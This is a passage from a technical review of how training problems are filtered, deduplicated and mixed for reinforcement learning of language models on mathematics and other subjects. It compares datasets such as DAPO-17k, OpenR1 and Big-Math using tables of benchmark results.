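Only the fourth filter in the table has been tested directly. Akter and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on a mixture of mathematics and general questions, with and without the questions the smaller model could answer. Removing those questions raised the average score over seven tests from 65.8 to 68.0. About 60% of that gain came from the two mathematics tests, one of which has only 40 questions, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The improvement is consistent with the derivation, because a 32-billion-parameter model would solve most of those easy questions every time.

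Solve rates estimated from a few responses are rough. Hou and colleagues sampled 16 responses per problem and kept the problems with one to four correct. A problem with a true solve rate of 20% passes this filter 77% of the time, compared with 56% for a problem at 5% and 15% for one at 1%.

The filter is also meant to remove problems with wrong answer keys, but it does this less reliably. An easy problem with a wrong key looks hard because few responses match the key. If 50 of 1,000 problems have wrong keys, and the filter keeps 30 of those and 285 of the other 950, the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 9.5%.

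Dropping the problems that no model solves also removes some of the hardest sound problems. Muennighoff and colleagues drop unsolved problems because they "may be impossible to solve", and some surely are, but the responses look the same when a problem is sound and very hard. If 100 sound problems each have a solve rate of 1%, about 85 of them will go unsolved after 16 attempts each, and about 53 after 64.

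The wrong keys that this filter removes are mostly inactive, so they waste computation but don't reward wrong answers. The reason to discard unsolved problems is therefore efficiency, and it weakens as the policy improves. A team could set these problems aside and test them again with a later model. The Ling Team partly does this by running DeepSeek-R1 on the problems its own model fails to solve.

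### Four kinds of variety

Researchers use "diversity" for several properties of a dataset, and a dataset can have one without the others.

- *Wording* varies when problems with the same solution use different language, as when Tom picks sweets instead of marbles.
- *Topic* varies within a subject, for example between counting and geometry.
- *Source* is where the problems came from, such as a school exam, an olympiad or a web forum. It affects style, difficulty and the usual form of the answer.
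- *Subject* varies when mathematics appears alongside chemistry or law.

Near-duplicate removal mainly targets problems with similar wording. Albalak and colleagues did it because a model might otherwise train on one problem too often without anyone noticing. Within the NuminaMath sources, they used MinHash, which cuts each text into short pieces and measures similarity as the number of pieces found in both texts divided by the number found in either. Two problems that share 60 of their 80 distinct pieces have a similarity of 0.75. To avoid comparing every pair in full, MinHash applies 128 hash functions to the pieces of each text and keeps the smallest value from each function. For each function, the chance that two texts have the same smallest value equals their similarity, so the share of matches among the 128 is a good estimate of it. The team removed problems with a similarity above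 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the source.

Albalak and colleagues then ran SemDeDup on the whole collection. The method compares embeddings and can also catch copies in which only the numbers differ. At a cosine similarity of 0.5, it matched 27,952 problems, including 7,694 from MATH and 7,664 from GSM8K. Huang and colleagues, by comparison, required 0.9 to call a training problem a leaked copy of a test problem. Albalak and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.2 to 0.95 and found that even the strictest grouped some unrelated problems, probably because short texts contain little for the method to compare. They chose a threshold at which they could find no remaining duplicates, so they probably removed some distinct problems too.

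Removing copies with changed numbers has a less clear benefit than removing exact copies. If Tom also had a white marble, for example, the answer would be 11 instead of 7. A policy that had memorised 7 would get this version wrong, so training on it rewards solving the problem rather than recalling the answer. But thousands of such variants would leave less room for other topics, and the ReSyn experiment suggests that variety helps even when the number of problems stays the same.

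### A few sources behind many datasets

Popular datasets draw on fewer sources than their number suggests. Using ATLAS, Huang and colleagues found that six sources supply 77% of the 1.45 million problems they traced: Chinese school exams, olympiads, a competition forum, the Math StackExchange site and two synthetic sets. The first two supply 44%. A team that merges several popular datasets may therefore add few new problems and give extra weight to those that occur in all of them.

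Huang and colleagues then compared six datasets after removing leaked test problems. They trained two Qwen3 base models on each dataset for 500 steps and averaged each model's scores on seven mathematics tests. The table also gives the larger model's score on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. The dataset sizes are from before the leaked problems were removed.

| Training set | Problems | 1.7B model | 8B model | 8B model on GPQA |
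|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.8 | 18.6 | 43.6 |
| OpenR1 | 220,000 | 14.0 | 25.0 | 42.4 |
| DeepMath-103K | 103,000 | 15.4 | 25.1 | 47.0 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 105,000 | 15.1 | 25.1 | 49.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 40,300 | 14.7 | 26.1 | 41.8 |
| DAPO-17k | 17,000 | 15.0 | 29.3 | 54.0 |
| DAPO++ | about 17,000 | 15.7 | 29.6 | 55.4 |

Training on the largest dataset gave the worst results with both models, and the two smallest gave the best results with the 8B model. This does not mean that small datasets are better, because every run used 64,000 problems, counting repeats. That was almost four passes through DAPO-17k but less than a third of OpenR1. The comparison therefore measures the average usefulness of the problems in each set, not the benefit of having more of them.

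DAPO-17k's lead with the 8B model is probably real. It beat the other four existing datasets on OlympiadBench, AMC 2023 and both AIME exams, so the lead does not depend on one small test. With the 1.7B model, the six averages lie within 1.7 points of each other and the order changes, with DeepMath-103K second instead of joint fourth. A team therefore cannot safely choose a dataset for a large model by testing it on a small one.

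Huang and colleagues built DAPO++ by replacing the leaked problems in DAPO-17k with problems from Math StackExchange. The 8B model scores 0.3 points higher when trained on DAPO++ than on the cleaned DAPO-17k, but this lead disappears if one uses the average of 29.6 that they report for the cleaned DAPO-17k in another table.

The science scores vary more than the mathematics scores. All six datasets contain only mathematics problems, but two of them slightly lowered the 8B model's GPQA score, while DAPO++ raised it by almost 12 points. The choice of mathematics problems can therefore greatly affect performance outside mathematics, though nobody has yet isolated the reasons.

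### One model per source

Huang and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each source to learn which ones were responsible. They call this method source-level counterfactual attribution. They compared each copy with the untrained model on the usual tests and on the source's own problems. The table shows some of the test results. Its averages cover eight tests because they include MATH-500, and the last column uses 4 or 32 attempts depending on the test.

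| Source | Problems | Pass@1 | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.5 | 35.7 |
| GSM8K | 14,869 | 7.6 | 25.1 |
| Olympiads | 296,998 | 19.6 | 38.9 |
| Basic arithmetic | 1,829 | 20.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH | 9,877 | 20.6 | 36.2 |
| Chinese school exams | 342,217 | 21.2 | 40.8 |
| Orca-Math | 125,311 | 21.4 | 37.2 |
| synthetic_math | 149,520 | 21.9 | 37.9 |

Synthetic_math, one of the two synthetic sets that Albalak and colleagues left out of Big-Math, has the best pass@1 of all the sources. The other, synthetic_amc, scored 19.7. All the sources except GSM8K scored between 19.6 and 21.9. Each source had only one run, so differences this small are weak evidence of which is best, but they don't support excluding either synthetic set.

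GSM8K's poor result is hard to explain. Its problems may be too easy, but the basic arithmetic problems are also easy, and training on them worked well. The team kept the version of each model that scored best on MATH-500 during training. An early version should have scored close to the untrained model's 48.4, but the GSM8K model scored 25.9. Something may have gone wrong in that run, so the result is weak evidence against the dataset.

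For the second comparison, the team gave each problem one of four labels according to whether the model solved it before and after training. Problems that went from wrong to right count as learnable. With a single attempt each time, this label is very noisy. A problem with a 50% solve rate both before and after training will still go from wrong to right a quarter of the time.

Huang and colleagues combined these labels with other measures into a score meant to predict how well a dataset will train a model. With the 8B model, the score's ranking of the six datasets correlates at 0.94 with their actual ranking. This is a poor test of prediction because the score includes each trained model's improvement on MATH-500, so a team can compute it only after training. A search also set the score's 14 weights, which is a large number for six datasets. The version for the smallest models makes little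 sense as a measure of quality, because it gives negative weight to problems that the model learned to solve and positive weight to problems that it stopped solving.

### Mixing subjects

Strict filters favour mathematics because its answers are easy to check. If training on mathematics improved reasoning in every subject equally, this bias would cost nothing. Akter and colleagues tested whether it does by training Qwen2.5-7B on different mixtures of mathematics and general questions. The general questions covered science, law, economics and other fields. The researchers used three sources:

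1. The training questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.
2. Natural Reasoning, a set of open-ended questions.
3. Their own multiple-choice questions. Some came from textbooks. For those that a model wrote from scratch, the answer key was the majority vote of several DeepSeek-R1 responses.

To keep the answers checkable, they dropped open-ended questions with reference answers longer than ten words. These are the averages for five general tests and two mathematics tests.

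| Training questions | General tests | Mathematics tests | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 44.2 | 44.8 |
| General only | 49.2 | 63.6 | 53.3 |
| All sources in proportion to size | 50.5 | 68.5 | 55.7 |
| Two thirds general, one third mathematics | 52.8 | 71.3 | 58.1 |
| Mathematics only | 51.2 | 74.3 | 57.8 |

Akter and colleagues conclude that training on mathematics alone is insufficient, and report that the best mixture raised average accuracy on the general tests by 1.61 points. Over all seven tests the gain is 0.3 points, because the model trained on the mixture scored three points lower on mathematics. Most of that loss comes from two questions on AMC 2023. The model's correct answers were also 28% shorter on average, which makes it cheaper to run.

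Training on mathematics alone also gave scores two points higher on the general tests than training on general questions alone. Mathematics may be better practice for reasoning, but the two sets differ in other ways. About three quarters of the general questions were multiple choice, which lets a model earn rewards by guessing, and some of the answer keys came from a vote. Removing the options from the multiple-choice questions in the proportional mixture raised the overall average by 1.2 points. In the general-only set, asking for just the letter of an option instead of its full text raised scores on the general tests by 1.8 points, because the checker required an exact match and marked answers wrong for small differences in wording. More accurate rewards on the general questions therefore helped about as much as adding those questions to mathematics.

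Training on a single source of mathematics problems could hurt performance outside mathematics. The model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 45.0 to 31.6 after training on MATH alone, but rose to 52.1 after training on NuminaMath alone. Variety might explain the difference, since NuminaMath contains many kinds of problem, including multiple-choice exam questions. But a model trained only to give boxed formulas may also become less likely to answer with a letter.

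The Ling Team found that mixing mathematics and code problems in training can lower scores. It trained three models, one on mathematics, one on code and one on both, and the model trained on both never scored best on AIME or on LiveCodeBench, the programming test. The table shows the results for Ring-lite, including a two-stage run that used mathematics problems first and then code and science problems.

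| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 78.5 | 67.6 | 61.6 | 61.1 |
| Code only | 73.1 | 64.7 | 61.3 | 59.3 |
| Mathematics and code mixed | 76.8 | 66.6 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| Mathematics, then code and science | 78.5 | 67.7 | 61.9 | 61.8 |

The team attributes the lower scores to conflict between subjects, but the cause may simply be that a mixed run of the same length includes fewer problems of each kind. The team recommends training in two stages, which scored higher than mixing everything from the start. Compared with training on mathematics alone, however, the second stage added only 0.7 points in programming and 0.3 in science. Excluding code and science would therefore have lowered this model's scores only slightly, at least on these tests.

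The two experiments agree fairly well. Training on mathematics also improves results in other subjects with definite answers, and adding those subjects to the training data raises scores on their own tests by about one or two more points. Neither experiment tested subjects in which good answers are long or open to dispute, the subjects that a strict filter removes most completely.

### Training on very few problems

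If most of the benefit comes from a small number of problems, a filter can discard nearly all the others without losing much. The most extreme evidence comes from an experiment that trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, repeated to fill every batch. The model's MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on a set of about 1,200 problems that included this one did no better.

The format-only reward in the same study produced about three quarters of that gain. Some of the rest may come from recall, given how much of MATH-500 the larger Qwen2.5-Math model had memorised. The study also reports smaller gains for a Llama model, which has not been shown to have memorised the test.

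Two other experiments with more problems gave similar results. In Yang, Zhu and colleagues' runs with inactive wrong keys, 80 usable problems produced more than half the gain that 720 did. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, training on 1,829 basic arithmetic problems worked as well as training on 297,000 olympiad problems. The arithmetic model was trained on each problem about 35 times, so repetition with correct keys did no visible harm there.

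Simple sums are unlikely to teach as much mathematics as olympiad problems, so this small model more likely gained something common to both runs, such as better presentation or more reliable use of skills it already had. No run used a format reward or a random reward to test this.

Contamination is another possible explanation, because these results also come from Qwen models. On AIME 2025, the safer test, the arithmetic source raised the 1.7B model's score from 2.3 to 4.6, a gain of less than one question out of 30, and no source added much more than one question. The large gains from tiny training sets come mostly from tests that the models may have seen.

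The choice of problems did affect the 8B model's scores on AIME 2025, which rose from 10.5 to between 15.4 and 22.6, depending on the dataset. A few problems may be enough to bring out what a model can already do, while further progress depends more on having suitable problems. That would reconcile the results, but it needs to be tested by training the same 8B model on, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 problems from one source.

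A small set also runs out of useful problems sooner, because the policy learns to solve them every time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run used about 333,000 questions counting repeats, which would be about 20 passes through DAPO-17k. But training on majority votes instead of answer keys tends to collapse when there are many problems.

### The cost of strict filtering

Filtering out half of a dataset may not hurt a short training run. A run that uses 64,000 problems, counting repeats, needs only about two passes through 30,000 sound ones. The harm comes from losing particular kinds of problem.

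Filters can also remove suitable problems by accident. Muennighoff and colleagues removed any problem from their mathematics set that contained words such as "How" or "Explain", because such questions may have no answer that a program can verify. Applied literally, this rule also removes every question that begins "How many", although its answer is a number. Their test for guessable answers removes a problem if a small model answers it correctly without written reasoning in any of eight tries. If the model has a 10% chance of success on each try, the problem will be removed 57% of the time. The test removes problems that the model can solve without writing out its reasoning, as well as those it answers by lucky guessing.

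The larger loss is in subjects other than mathematics. The Ling Team finished with more than 73,000 mathematics problems, about 14,000 programming problems and 3,833 science problems, so mathematics made up about 80% of the total. The team started its science training with open datasets, then tried synthetic problems. It abandoned both sources because the problems were too easy and their answers were hard to verify, and ended up using human-annotated questions from olympiads and graduate exams.

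Whether to train on such a narrow set depends on what the model is for. For a model that will mostly do mathematics, the evidence favours the narrow set, since training on mathematics alone gave the best mathematics scores in both mixing experiments, apart from a tie on AIME with the two-stage run. A general model trained this way would lose a point or two on general tests, and perhaps more on kinds of question that these tests leave out. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the loss on TheoremQA was five points.

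A team can apply different standards to different subjects. Sound mathematics problems are plentiful, even after filters as strict as Big-Math's, so a team loses almost nothing by replacing a doubtful one. With fewer than 4,000 science problems, each wrongly discarded item is a larger loss, so it makes more sense to pay someone to check a doubtful answer or rewrite an ambiguous question.
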